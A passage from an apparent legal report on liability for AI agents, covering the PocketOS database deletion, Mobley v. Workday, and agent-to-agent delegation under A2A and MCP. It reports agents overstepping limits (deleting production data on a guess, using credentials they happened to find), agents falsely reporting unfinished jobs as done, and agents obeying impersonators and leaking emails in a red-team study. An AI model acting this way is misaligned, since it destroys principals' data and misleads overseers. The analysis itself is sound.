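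Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one project or one environment, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Both are partly right, because Railway did offer narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab lists none that a customer could limit to changing domains. If PocketOS needed the token for its live service, a token for that project alone might still have been able to delete the live database.

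### What each company controlled

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS, the deployer | The task, the project's written rules, the files within the agent's reach | Kept the token away from the agent and a recent backup somewhere else |
| Anysphere, the agent vendor | Cursor's standing instructions, tools and confirmation steps | Made Cursor wait for a person's approval before sending the request |
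| Anthropic, the model provider | The model's training, and access to the model | Trained the model to ask before destructive steps |
| Railway, the cloud provider | The types of token, the deletion interface, the location of the backups | Delayed the deletion by 48 hours, as its website already did |

Crane complains that Anysphere advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but does not say whether PocketOS had allowed Cursor to run commands without approval. If PocketOS had, Anysphere has a much better defence.

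### Instructions and access

PocketOS and Anysphere both tried to control the agent by telling it what not to do. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent cited a rule against guessing and another against running destructive commands in git, which tracks versions of code, unless the user requested them. It wrote that it had broken every principle it was given. Because a model composes such an explanation afterwards, this is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It is better evidence of what the rules were, since Crane says they match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own.

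The git rule didn't strictly cover deleting a storage volume. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that the agent had orders not to touch production, but Crane's post quotes no such order. A rule that did cover the deletion might have failed too. Leung and colleagues argue that a written rule is not a boundary if the agent can still do what the rule forbids, and they give PocketOS zero out of three for control.

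Control by access depends instead on which credentials the agent can use and which requests other systems accept. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) separates an agent's mandate, which is what the available evidence shows it was supposed to do, from its effective authority, which is what it can cause. The paper describes three developers who had switched off approvals on machines that could reach production databases. Two of the developers' agents deleted tables there. Both tables were temporary and the deletions were harmless, but nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting an important table.

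*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes an experiment close to the PocketOS situation, in which small open models had limited database accounts and one of the tables contained an administrator's credential. Agents used the credential in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but most never saw it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. These models are far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, so the rate provides little evidence about PocketOS, but the result makes it hard to argue that an agent using a password it finds by chance is a freak event.

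On four of the database systems that Kaya and colleagues tested, limiting the accounts' access barely reduced the loss of original records, partly because the accounts could still make ordinary deletions. Backups did better in a separate test without any model, where the vendors' basic backup setups undid every loss of protected records on four systems. Kaya and colleagues also compare PocketOS with two earlier deletions, by a Replit agent in 2025 and by a coding agent at DataTalks.Club in February 2026. Instructions failed in all three cases, and the data survived because someone had a copy that the agent couldn't reach.

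### How the ranking changes

| Standard | If control means instructions | If control means access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effective control | PocketOS, then Anysphere; Anthropic and Railway directed nothing | Railway, PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic |
| Overall control | PocketOS and Anysphere, then Anthropic, then Railway | PocketOS, then the three suppliers, whose support alone is not enough |
| Agency law | PocketOS, Anysphere, Anthropic, Railway | The same order |

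The effective control test applies most naturally to the staging task. PocketOS set that task, so it is the first candidate for liability, and the agent's disobedience would not excuse PocketOS if it controlled the work. Anysphere wrote general instructions for Cursor but had no part in this job. Railway gave the agent no instructions and was not in the delegation chain, since nobody had passed it any part of the task.

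If control means access, Railway had the most control rather than the least. Its interface could have delayed the deletion regardless of how the agent behaved, which model was running or what rules PocketOS had written. Within days, Railway introduced the same 48-hour delay for deletions through the API. PocketOS comes next because it could have removed the token. Anysphere could have blocked the command before it was sent, though perhaps only if the program had flagged it as dangerous. Anthropic could only have made such a command less likely.

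The International Court of Justice would not accept unused power of this kind as effective control. Access is closer to a commander's effective control, but a commander must also have had reason to know of the crimes. The companies also differ in what they knew. Railway knew that its API lacked a safeguard that its website had. PocketOS may not have known how powerful the token was, but Crane himself reports that Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

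The overall control test puts more weight on organising the work. Anysphere comes closer to meeting it than someone who only supplies weapons, because its program determines how the agent plans, which tools it gets and when it stops to ask. Railway only supplied a service that the agent used.

Agency law ranks the parties in the same order either way. An employer decides what a worker does and what the worker can access, and PocketOS, as the deployer, largely made both decisions. A company whose weak security lets an agent in doesn't become the agent's employer. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* summarises Ayres and Balkin as assigning responsibility to the people or companies in the position of principal. PocketOS fits that position most naturally. Anysphere could be a second principal on the reasoning of *Viasystems*, where two companies shared control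 of one worker.

### A model provider that cannot see the customer's systems

Anthropic's model wrote the deletion command, so the command existed on the computers hosting the model before Cursor sent it to Railway. But the command identified the volume only by a string of characters. The agent's explanation was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and a reviewer at Anthropic reading the same text would have had little basis for knowing that the guess was wrong.

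Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let it suspend a customer's access if, for instance, it reasonably believes the customer is breaking its usage policy. With a day's warning, that might amount to a commander's power to prevent, but Anthropic had only nine seconds and no way to tell a live volume from a test one. A provider in this position lacks effective control in either sense, because it neither directed the task nor had a practical chance to stop the deletion. The answer could change if the provider had seen the same customer's agent try to delete production data the week before.

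The case for overall control through training is stronger than it first looks. A militia's fighters have their own aims before a foreign state trains them, whereas nearly all of a model's dispositions come from its training. Anthropic, the provider, also kept the model running throughout the job, and in that respect contributed more to each step than American instructors did to a Contra raid.

Overall control requires some part in planning the conduct, and training a general-purpose model is not planning the repair of PocketOS's staging environment. If training counted as planning, Anthropic would have overall control of every customer's agents, including those it could not observe. A claimant would do better to argue that Anthropic trained or tested the model carelessly. The claimant would then have to show that Anthropic should have foreseen this kind of behaviour and could reasonably have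 reduced it, but not that it had any control over PocketOS.

### How contracts move the loss

Companies in a delegation chain can agree in advance who bears a loss, without waiting for a court to decide how responsible each one is. The standard contracts put most of the loss on the customer.

Under Anthropic's terms in force in November 2026, customers must judge whether outputs suit their purpose and whether a person should review them. Anthropic supplies the service "as is". Even for negligence, neither side is liable for lost profits or lost data, or for more than the previous 12 months' fees. Anthropic promises to cover its customers against outsiders' claims (an indemnity) only when those claims concern intellectual property.

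The December 2026 version of Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* also caps liability at 12 months' fees and limits the indemnity to intellectual property. Customers who let Cursor run code without review accept all the risks, expressly including data loss, and every customer must keep its own backups. Gross negligence lifts the cap but not the separate exclusion for lost data. For customers without such an agreement, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* set the cap at six months' fees or $100, whichever is more. A company paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200 under those terms and $2,400 under the master agreement.

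It isn't public which contract PocketOS had, and these versions date from after the deletion. But *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Anysphere had already assigned its users the risk of relying on AI suggestions in June 2025.

The master agreement does give a customer one basis for a claim, Anysphere's warranty that its service will work substantially as its documentation describes. Crane quotes a documented promise of guardrails against destructive commands. PocketOS might prove a breach and still recover very little, because the exclusion and the cap apply to warranty claims too.

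PocketOS may have had no contract with Anthropic. If it used Claude through its Cursor subscription, Anthropic's customer was Anysphere. The liability cap in Anysphere's master agreement protects Anysphere and its affiliates, not its model suppliers. In that case, PocketOS could sue Anthropic in negligence without either company's cap limiting the claim, although it would face other obstacles.

The contracts can also shift the cost of an outsider's claim from a vendor to its customer. Anthropic's customers must cover it against outsiders' claims related to text or data that they or their users submitted, and the cap doesn't apply to that obligation. If a rental firm sued Anthropic over the deletion, Anthropic could try to make Anysphere pay. Anysphere could recover the money from PocketOS only if PocketOS had broken its own agreement or supplied infringing data. An insurer that compensates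 PocketOS is in no better position because, as Leung and colleagues point out, its right to recover from vendors depends on the same caps and on what records the vendors will hand over.

A later dispute suggests how such terms work in practice. In *Critical Windows Data-Loss Incident* (2026), a Cursor user reports losing the contents of a whole drive in August while the agent was working on a different one. The user says Anysphere's response relied partly on its limits of liability and came before any detailed technical explanation. SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere the next day, and the user asked which company was now responsible. This is only the user's account, and the user hadn't yet established exactly which command caused the loss.

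Putting the loss on the customer makes sense for the stored token, since PocketOS was best placed to remove it. It makes less sense for the lack of a confirmation step that only Anysphere could build. A liability cap of a few thousand dollars gives a vendor little financial reason to build one, although bad publicity can also motivate it. Railway changed its interface within days, without a court order.

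### The customer at the rental counter

Suppose a driver arrives on that Saturday, finds no booking and pays for a more expensive car elsewhere. The driver never agreed to Anthropic's or Anysphere's terms. A contract binds only the parties to it, so two companies cannot agree to take away a stranger's right to sue. Anysphere's agreement states that outsiders have no rights or remedies under it, which stops them from enforcing the agreement but doesn't remove a separate negligence claim.

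But such a claim probably doesn't exist. Courts readily allow negligence claims for injury and damaged property, but usually not for money lost without either. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), careless contractors cut the power cable to an English factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the profit on it, but not the profit on metal it couldn't melt during the outage. The California Supreme Court ruled similarly in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), refusing claims by businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove residents away. Judges worry that one careless act could otherwise create unlimited claims, and deleting a database shared by many rental firms is a good example of such an act.

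Courts have made exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), an airport restaurant could sue a contractor for delays in renovating its premises, although the landlord had hired the contractor, because the work was meant specifically to affect the restaurant. A rental firm could make a similar argument against PocketOS, but it already has a contract with PocketOS. The argument is much weaker against Anthropic, which had probably never heard of the firm. A rental firm might also argue that deleting its records damaged its property. Courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property, and since Railway recovered everything, most of the remaining loss is lost business and a weekend's work.

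Section 1714.46 removes a defence but does not create a duty to protect strangers from financial loss, so it would not fill this gap. It might not cover Railway at all, because Railway supplied the database and not the AI.

The driver's realistic claim is against the rental firm, for failing to provide the promised car. The firm can then claim against PocketOS under their contract, and PocketOS against its suppliers, until a cap or an exclusion stops the claim. But if the missing record had been a warning about faulty brakes and the driver had crashed, the driver could sue any careless company in the chain for the physical harm. The other exhibitor could do the same for the stand destroyed in the trade fair fire. In both cases, the companies' contracts would decide only how they shared the damages.

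## One vendor acting for many employers: Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* involves one supplier and hundreds of deployers, unlike the PocketOS deletion, which involved several suppliers and a single deployer. Derek Mobley sued only the supplier, Workday, which sells personnel software, including tools that screen job applications. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down.

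The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) summarises Mobley's allegations. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He also says Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing there. He blames Workday's AI, which he says learned from biased data and disadvantages applicants because of race, age and disability. No court has yet decided whether he is right.

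### An agent but not an employment agency

The federal laws Mobley relies on cover employers and employment agencies, so he had to show that a software vendor could be either. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace (2024) notes that the complaint didn't say whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. His amended complaint argued that Workday was an employment agency, an agent of the employers or an "indirect employer", meaning a company that interferes with someone's job at another company. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported him on all three arguments, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

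In July 2024 Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. An employment agency finds workers for employers, but Mobley had found the jobs himself, on sites such as LinkedIn, and encountered Workday only when he applied.

Judge Lin let the case continue on the argument that Workday was the employers' agent. The anti-discrimination statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and appeals courts had already applied this wording to outside companies. In *Spirt* (1982), for example, a benefits administrator used mortality tables that gave men higher pensions than women. The court held the administrator liable because the employer had delegated employee benefits to it. Lin concluded that an outside company can be liable as an employer if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or choosing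 whom to interview.

It made no difference to the judge that software did the work. Otherwise, the administrator in *Spirt* could have avoided liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

### Why a spreadsheet is different

Lin accepted that most software vendors are not agents of their customers. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and reject everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections has a part in the decision. But Workday's tools allegedly go beyond applying the employer's rules by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

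The difference depends on who supplies the criteria, not on how advanced the software is. Lin later excluded from the case anyone whom Workday's software had screened only on criteria the employer chose. The same product can therefore be a passive tool for one employer and perform a delegated function for another. An AI agent told to discard applicants without a nursing licence is much like the spreadsheet, but if a recruiter asks it for the ten best applicants, it has to supply the criteria itself.

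Lin's order mentions delegation to an "automated agent", but the legal agent is the company, Workday. Her ruling is therefore consistent with the Restatement's position that software can't be an agent.

### A delegate with the employer's duties

Agency law usually makes the principal liable for what the agent does. An agent who injures someone carelessly is also personally liable, but doesn't normally take on duties that the law imposes only on the principal. Under the discrimination statutes, however, a company that accepts a delegated hiring function also takes on the employer's duty not to discriminate. Mobley can therefore sue Workday without first proving that a particular employer broke the law.

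Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had aided and abetted discrimination under California law, because he hadn't identified an employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew about the discrimination. But the California Supreme Court had held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that the same law could make a company that carried out medical screening for employers directly liable as their agent.

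Employers remain responsible too, since they can't escape these laws by delegating. Lin's main reason for also holding the vendor liable was that otherwise nobody might be liable in some cases. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination.

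That example is less relevant to the claims that survived. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday wanted to discriminate. The remaining federal claims are for disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, whether or not anyone intended it. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without knowing how its software works, so there is no complete gap in liability. The practical argument is stronger, because one rejection is very weak evidence against one employer, but 100 rejections across many industries may indicate a problem with the software those employers share.

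### 1.1 billion rejections

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which similarly affected people can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI but not recommended. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. Preliminary certification only allowed the lawyers to notify potential members.

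Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had ended in rejection through its software during this period, and warned that notice could go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from learning about the case. The figure includes applicants under 40 and rejections by employers that had switched the AI features off, so it is not a count of rejections by AI.

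In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* More than 15,000 people have joined the collective. In June 2026 she ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its California headquarters. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) adds that she allowed a claim that the software identifies people with disabilities from signs such as employment gaps.

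The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The age claim could also fail on appeal, because Lin disagreed with two federal appeals courts elsewhere that have held that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department in April 2025 to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order doesn't prevent private plaintiffs from bringing disparate-impact claims.

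### Workday's objection that employers decide

Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute. Its customers switch the AI features on and configure them, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that the court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent.

In 2025 Workday went further and denied that it recommended or screened out anyone. Judge Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and rates the match from "strong" to "low". She held that software can participate in a decision without making it alone, so a "low" score could count as a denied recommendation even if a recruiter made the final choice.

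This is a good answer to the legal objection, because a human assistant who draws up a shortlist takes part in hiring even if the manager is free to ignore the list. But the plaintiffs still have to prove that the scores made a difference, and a recruiter who never looked at the scores can't have relied on them.

Bot Mutiny reports Workday's argument that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The similarity proves little by itself, because most job applications fail at any employer. A better test would be whether older applicants did worse than comparable younger ones at employers that had enabled the features. The plaintiffs may struggle to show this because, according to Workday, the data they obtained doesn't include age and their expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

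Lin's reasoning is also in tension with the common law, which requires an agent to act subject to the principal's control. The federal appeals court for California had refused to hold individual supervisors liable under these statutes, partly because employers control them closely and will correct them. Lin distinguished Workday because its tools were not alleged to be under its customers' "tight control". This made weak control by the employers a reason to hold the vendor liable, but Workday could reply that weak control means it isn't an agent.

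The two positions are compatible if the *right* to control is enough. An employer can switch off Candidate Skills Match, though it may be unable to change how the tool compares skills. But a court applying the common-law definition strictly might want evidence of more control.

### Model providers and subagents

If the vendor's screening tool runs on another company's general-purpose language model, the model's provider should be treated more like the spreadsheet maker, even though the model does far more than a spreadsheet. The model reads the applications, which would make its provider liable if participation by the software were enough. But the employers delegated screening to the vendor, which wrote the prompts and decided how to use the results. The provider may not even know that anyone is using its model for hiring.

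By contrast, a provider that sells a model specifically for ranking job candidates could be a legal subagent if it agrees to rank applicants for the employers and they have consented to the vendor passing on that work. Judge Lin has not had to decide this, but one of Workday's features raises a similar question. Workday told the court, without offering evidence, that its Assessment Connector only links employers to other companies' AI. If that is true, those companies are more plausibly the employers' delegates for that feature than Workday is.

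Liability is easier to assign among software subagents inside the vendor's own system. One might extract skills from a CV, a second compare them with the job posting and a third rank the candidates. The vendor would be responsible for the whole function, whichever subagent caused the problem.

The plaintiff must still identify the practice that caused the disparity. For now, Lin has treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a single practice. Title VII, the federal statute on race and sex discrimination, expressly allows a plaintiff to challenge a whole decision-making process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. That could help plaintiffs when subagents leave no usable record of what each one contributed.

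If an outside company does one step of screening applicants, its liability should depend on what that step involves. A company that only copies dates from CVs isn't choosing anyone, but one that decides which experience is relevant has taken over part of the employer's choice, even if another company produces the final ranking.

### When no statute mentions agents

Some statutes cover vendors without mentioning agents. The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination that makes housing unavailable, but doesn't limit the prohibition to landlords. In *Louis v. SafeRent* (2023), a federal court in Massachusetts allowed rental applicants to sue a company that scored them for landlords.

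The exhibitor whose stand burned down in the crate example has no such statute to rely on. A freight-software vendor doesn't take on all of the instrument maker's duties just because the maker delegates shipping to it. Under the closest rule in American common law, someone who undertakes to perform a duty that another person owes to third parties may be liable if they do it carelessly and cause physical harm. A vendor that agreed to prepare the maker's dangerous-goods declarations could fall under this rule, but one that only supplied a booking tool probably wouldn't.

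Even then, the exhibitor would have to prove carelessness, which Mobley doesn't have to do. The rule also wouldn't help the driver in the PocketOS example, whose loss was only financial. *Mobley* is therefore a weak precedent outside discrimination law, but legislators could use it as a model for statutes that impose a duty on anyone to whom a company delegates a particular function.

### The control tests on the same facts

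Workday's scoring is its own conduct, so the effective control and overall control tests matter only if someone wants to hold Workday responsible for what the employers did.

| What happened | Effective control by Workday | Overall control by Workday | Delegated function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A recruiter rejects everyone over 40 using the employer's own filter | No | Possibly | No |
| Workday's AI gives an applicant a low score and the recruiter follows it | No, because Workday didn't direct the rejection | Possibly | Yes, if the scoring is discriminatory |
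| A prejudiced manager rejects an applicant with a high score | No | Possibly | No |

The effective control test is too narrow here, because Workday can influence many rejections without directing any of them. Workday arguably meets the overall control test, since it supplies the tools and helps organise each employer's application process. But that test could make Workday liable for a manager's prejudice that had nothing to do with its software. Lin's test limits Workday's liability to the work it took over.

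Under the delegated-function test, a claimant has to show which function the employer handed over and what the software did with it, but not who directed a particular rejection. Workday has acknowledged that it can see which customers enabled AI features and can retrieve an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consents.

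## Agents that choose other companies' agents while a task is running

Every employer in *Mobley* had at least decided to buy Workday's software. In one version of the crate example, nobody at the instrument maker chooses the freight broker. The maker's orchestrator finds the broker's agent while the task is running, the broker's agent then finds a carrier's agent, and the maker's staff may not learn either company's name until after the fire.

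### How one agent hires another

Two technical standards support this kind of delegation. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, covers one agent delegating work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, covers an agent's use of tools such as databases and payment services. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), reports that version 1.0 of A2A became final in March 2026 and that both standards have belonged to the same foundation since August.

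Under A2A, the maker's order to the broker goes through these steps:

1. The broker publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed address on its website. The card lists what the agent can do, where to send requests and what credentials a caller needs.
2. The maker's orchestrator reads the card and decides whether the broker suits the job. The card describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so a language model often has to make this judgement.
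3. The orchestrator obtains credentials separately and sends them with a message describing the shipment.
4. The broker's server checks the credentials and usually opens a task with its own ID. For a simple request, it may just reply.
5. The orchestrator follows the task's state, such as working, completed or rejected, and receives the result, here a booking confirmation.

The orchestrator doesn't see which model the broker uses, what instructions that model has or which carriers it considered. The A2A specification is designed to let agents work together without sharing their plans, memory or tools. The broker's agent sees only what the orchestrator sends. If the message leaves out the battery, the broker's agent can pause the task and ask for more information, but it can't look up the manager's original request.

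The maker can see even less of the carrier. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that a server must check the caller's permissions for every operation and list only the tasks the caller is allowed to see. The broker opened the task with the carrier, so the maker normally can't look it up. The maker can ask the broker to cancel its own order, but A2A doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

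A company can sign its agent card so that callers can detect tampering. Ghumare warns that a valid signature doesn't show whether the company should get the job. He also describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address where requests are sent. The software kits for A2A already include signature checks, so a victim alleging negligent selection could cite an orchestrator's choice of an agent with an unsigned card.

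The Model Context Protocol (MCP) works more like an ordinary request to a program. A server offers a list of tools, and the agent calls one by name. Since the July 2026 version, no session links a request to earlier ones. The protocol recommends that the calling program identify itself but does not require it. Each request must name the tool in a header, according to mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, and the example there also carries an access token.

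The March 2025 version of MCP added a system for granting such tokens, along with labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The June 2025 version required the calling program to specify which server a token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another.

A token shows that someone granted access, but not that the maker wanted this broker, at this price, for a crate with a battery in it. Tomašev and colleagues note that MCP doesn't cover liability, and that A2A has no built-in way for agents to agree on scope, cost and liability before work starts. They wrote before version 1.0, but none of the changes Ghumare lists would fill that gap.

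### No human chose the combination

In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that current rules assume a human authorised one particular AI system with an identifiable developer. When an orchestrator picks other companies' agents during a task, no human has chosen the combination that causes the harm. In Srinivasan's view, three established rules then each depend on a fact that is missing.

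The component-parts rule in product liability is roughly that a supplier of a sound component isn't liable for a dangerous finished product unless it took a substantial part in fitting the component into it, while the company that assembles the product is responsible for the whole. Srinivasan points out that this rule assumes the components are fixed and known in advance. The orchestrator's developer never specified the broker's or carrier's agent, so a court would have to decide whether the developer assembled anything.

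According to Srinivasan, employer liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and the chain of authorisation breaks when agents hire other companies' agents. The rules on joint wrongdoers, who contribute to the same harm, require evidence of what each contributed. Without a record of the messages between agents, a victim can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing fault.

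The argument about employers is the weakest of these, because an employer is liable for careless work within the scope of employment whether or not it authorised the careless act. Principals already consent to legal subagents they have never met, such as a freight forwarder's clerk. A company that lets its orchestrator hire outside agents has likewise consented to choices it can't predict. That consent may not extend to further hiring by those agents, though it might when hiring others is the agent's business, as with a freight broker that finds carriers.

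A2A also puts the maker in much the same position as the stevedores who borrowed the crane driver. Its orchestrator can specify where the crate should go but can't inspect or change how the broker's agent works. The broker and the carrier would each be responsible for their own agents, as the harbour board was for its driver. The maker could still be liable for letting its orchestrator choose agents carelessly. The analogy doesn't overcome the objection that software can't commit a wrong, but that objection applies equally when only one agent is involved.

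Srinivasan's argument about component parts is stronger, although a court could avoid the problem by treating the broker's agent as a service the maker bought rather than part of a product. Srinivasan also says that AB 316, the California law behind section 1714.46, doesn't specify which of several companies loses the autonomy defence, but its wording removes the defence for every company that developed, modified or used the AI. The section doesn't divide liability among those companies.

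The lack of evidence is the most serious difficulty. A2A gives each task an ID, but somebody has to store the record. Ghumare notes that the default setup keeps tasks only in memory, so they are lost if the program restarts.

Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who developed it, its instructions and its output. Each agent would also have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. In the crate example, a record of the first handoff would show that the orchestrator's instructions to the broker left out the battery. The identity should also link the agent to its deployer, because the developer of the broker's agent may be a software vendor that knows nothing about freight.

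Srinivasan asks legislators to decide how several developers should share liability when their agents combine without direct human authorisation. Srinivasan's options are joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption against the orchestrator's developer.

### When strangers give an agent orders

An outside agent takes requests from people who don't own it, so it has to distinguish a customer's order from one that only its owner may give. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied six agents that dealt with both owners and non-owners. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner who configured it and could change or withdraw its permissions. Each also had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, email and access to the chat service Discord. The agents could run commands on their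 machines without tool restrictions and could rewrite their own instructions.

For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, some making ordinary requests and others trying to break them. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to impersonation. The disclosure of 124 emails that Cheong and colleagues cite comes from this experiment. One agent that had no tool for deleting a confidential email disabled its whole email program instead, and didn't properly check that the information was gone. Several agents reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. But the agents resisted some manipulation, and one refused to help with forging emails.

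The researchers were looking for failures, so the results don't show how often failures happen. The agents also had far more access than a careful company would give to an agent that strangers can contact. Still, a deployer would now find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent obeying the wrong person.

Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing a displayed identity with verified authority. Similarly, under agency law, a stranger doesn't become a principal just by giving someone else's agent an order. If a stranger persuades the broker's agent to send the crate to another city, the agent still belongs to the broker, which set it up and can change its permissions.

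Under the effective control test, the stranger would be liable for directing that particular act, which the broker knew nothing about. The stranger should certainly be liable, but strangers on the internet are often hard to find. Using this test alone would also excuse the broker, which could have made its agent check who was asking. A negligence claim against the broker would cover that failure.

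### Who is bound by a contract that nobody read

The broker may want its fee, and the maker may object that no employee saw the order. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 to deal with such cases. The Model Law is a template for national legislation and binds nobody until a state enacts it. Under its rules, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it.

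Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes each action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL's guide to the law explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person doesn't have to know about each step, and an unexpected result isn't enough on its own to prevent attribution.

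The maker deployed the orchestrator, could limit what it did and wanted the crate shipped, so the order to the broker is attributable to the maker. The booking with the carrier is harder to attribute because the broker deployed the agent that made it, but may have been acting on the maker's behalf. The Model Law leaves this point to ordinary agency law, so the maker is a party to the carrier's contract only if the broker had actual or apparent authority to bind the maker.

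States can also adopt Article 8, an optional rule on unexpected actions. It stops the other party from relying on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, might meet the first condition. The second would be much harder to prove unless the organisers had some reason to know what he had asked for.

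Companies can reduce such disputes by agreeing on terms beforehand. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* with UNCITRAL, though the European Law Institute hasn't yet approved them.

The Model Law covers only the making and performance of contracts, and Article 7 leaves liability to other rules, so it wouldn't determine who pays for the burnt stand. It also doesn't affect any claim the maker might have against a company that supplied the orchestrator.

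### Dividing a $900,000 loss

Suppose the fire costs the other exhibitor $900,000 and a court finds three companies at fault. The maker, which developed its own orchestrator, is 40% responsible ($360,000) because the orchestrator didn't mention the battery. The broker is also 40% responsible ($360,000) because its agent never asked about dangerous goods. The carrier is 20% responsible ($180,000) because its staff didn't check the crate. The broker is insolvent and uninsured, so it pays nothing.

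| Rule | Maker pays | Carrier pays | Exhibitor bears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint and several liability, with the broker's share divided between the others | $600,000 | $300,000 | $0 |
| Several liability by share of fault | $360,000 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| Presumption against the orchestrator's developer, not rebutted | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same presumption, rebutted, with several liability afterwards | $360,000 | $180,000 | $360,000 |
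| Firebreak at the maker's orchestrator | $900,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Firebreak at the broker's agent | $360,000 | $0 | $540,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the exhibitor can collect the full $900,000 from either solvent company, which can then claim a contribution from the other. The figures here assume that the court divides the broker's unpaid share between the two companies in proportion to their fault, so the maker takes on $240,000 of it and the carrier $120,000. Without that adjustment, a carrier that paid everything might recover only the maker's own $360,000 and bear the other $540,000, three times its share.

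English law generally makes companies that cause the same damage jointly and severally liable. American states differ, but California keeps this rule for economic losses, which would include the stand.

Joint and several liability gives companies a reason to avoid partners with no money or insurance. A standard list of skills on an agent card doesn't show whether a company has either, so an orchestrator would need another source. Larger companies might respond by refusing to let their agents hire small or unknown firms. That would make the market less open, but it would also keep out firms that can't pay for the damage they cause.

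Several liability limits each company to its own share. The maker pays $360,000 whether it hires an insured broker or a penniless one, so it has little reason to check whether the broker can pay. If the broker can't, the exhibitor bears the broker's share, even though it had no say in who handled the crate. The rule also helps a company that runs its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with no assets.

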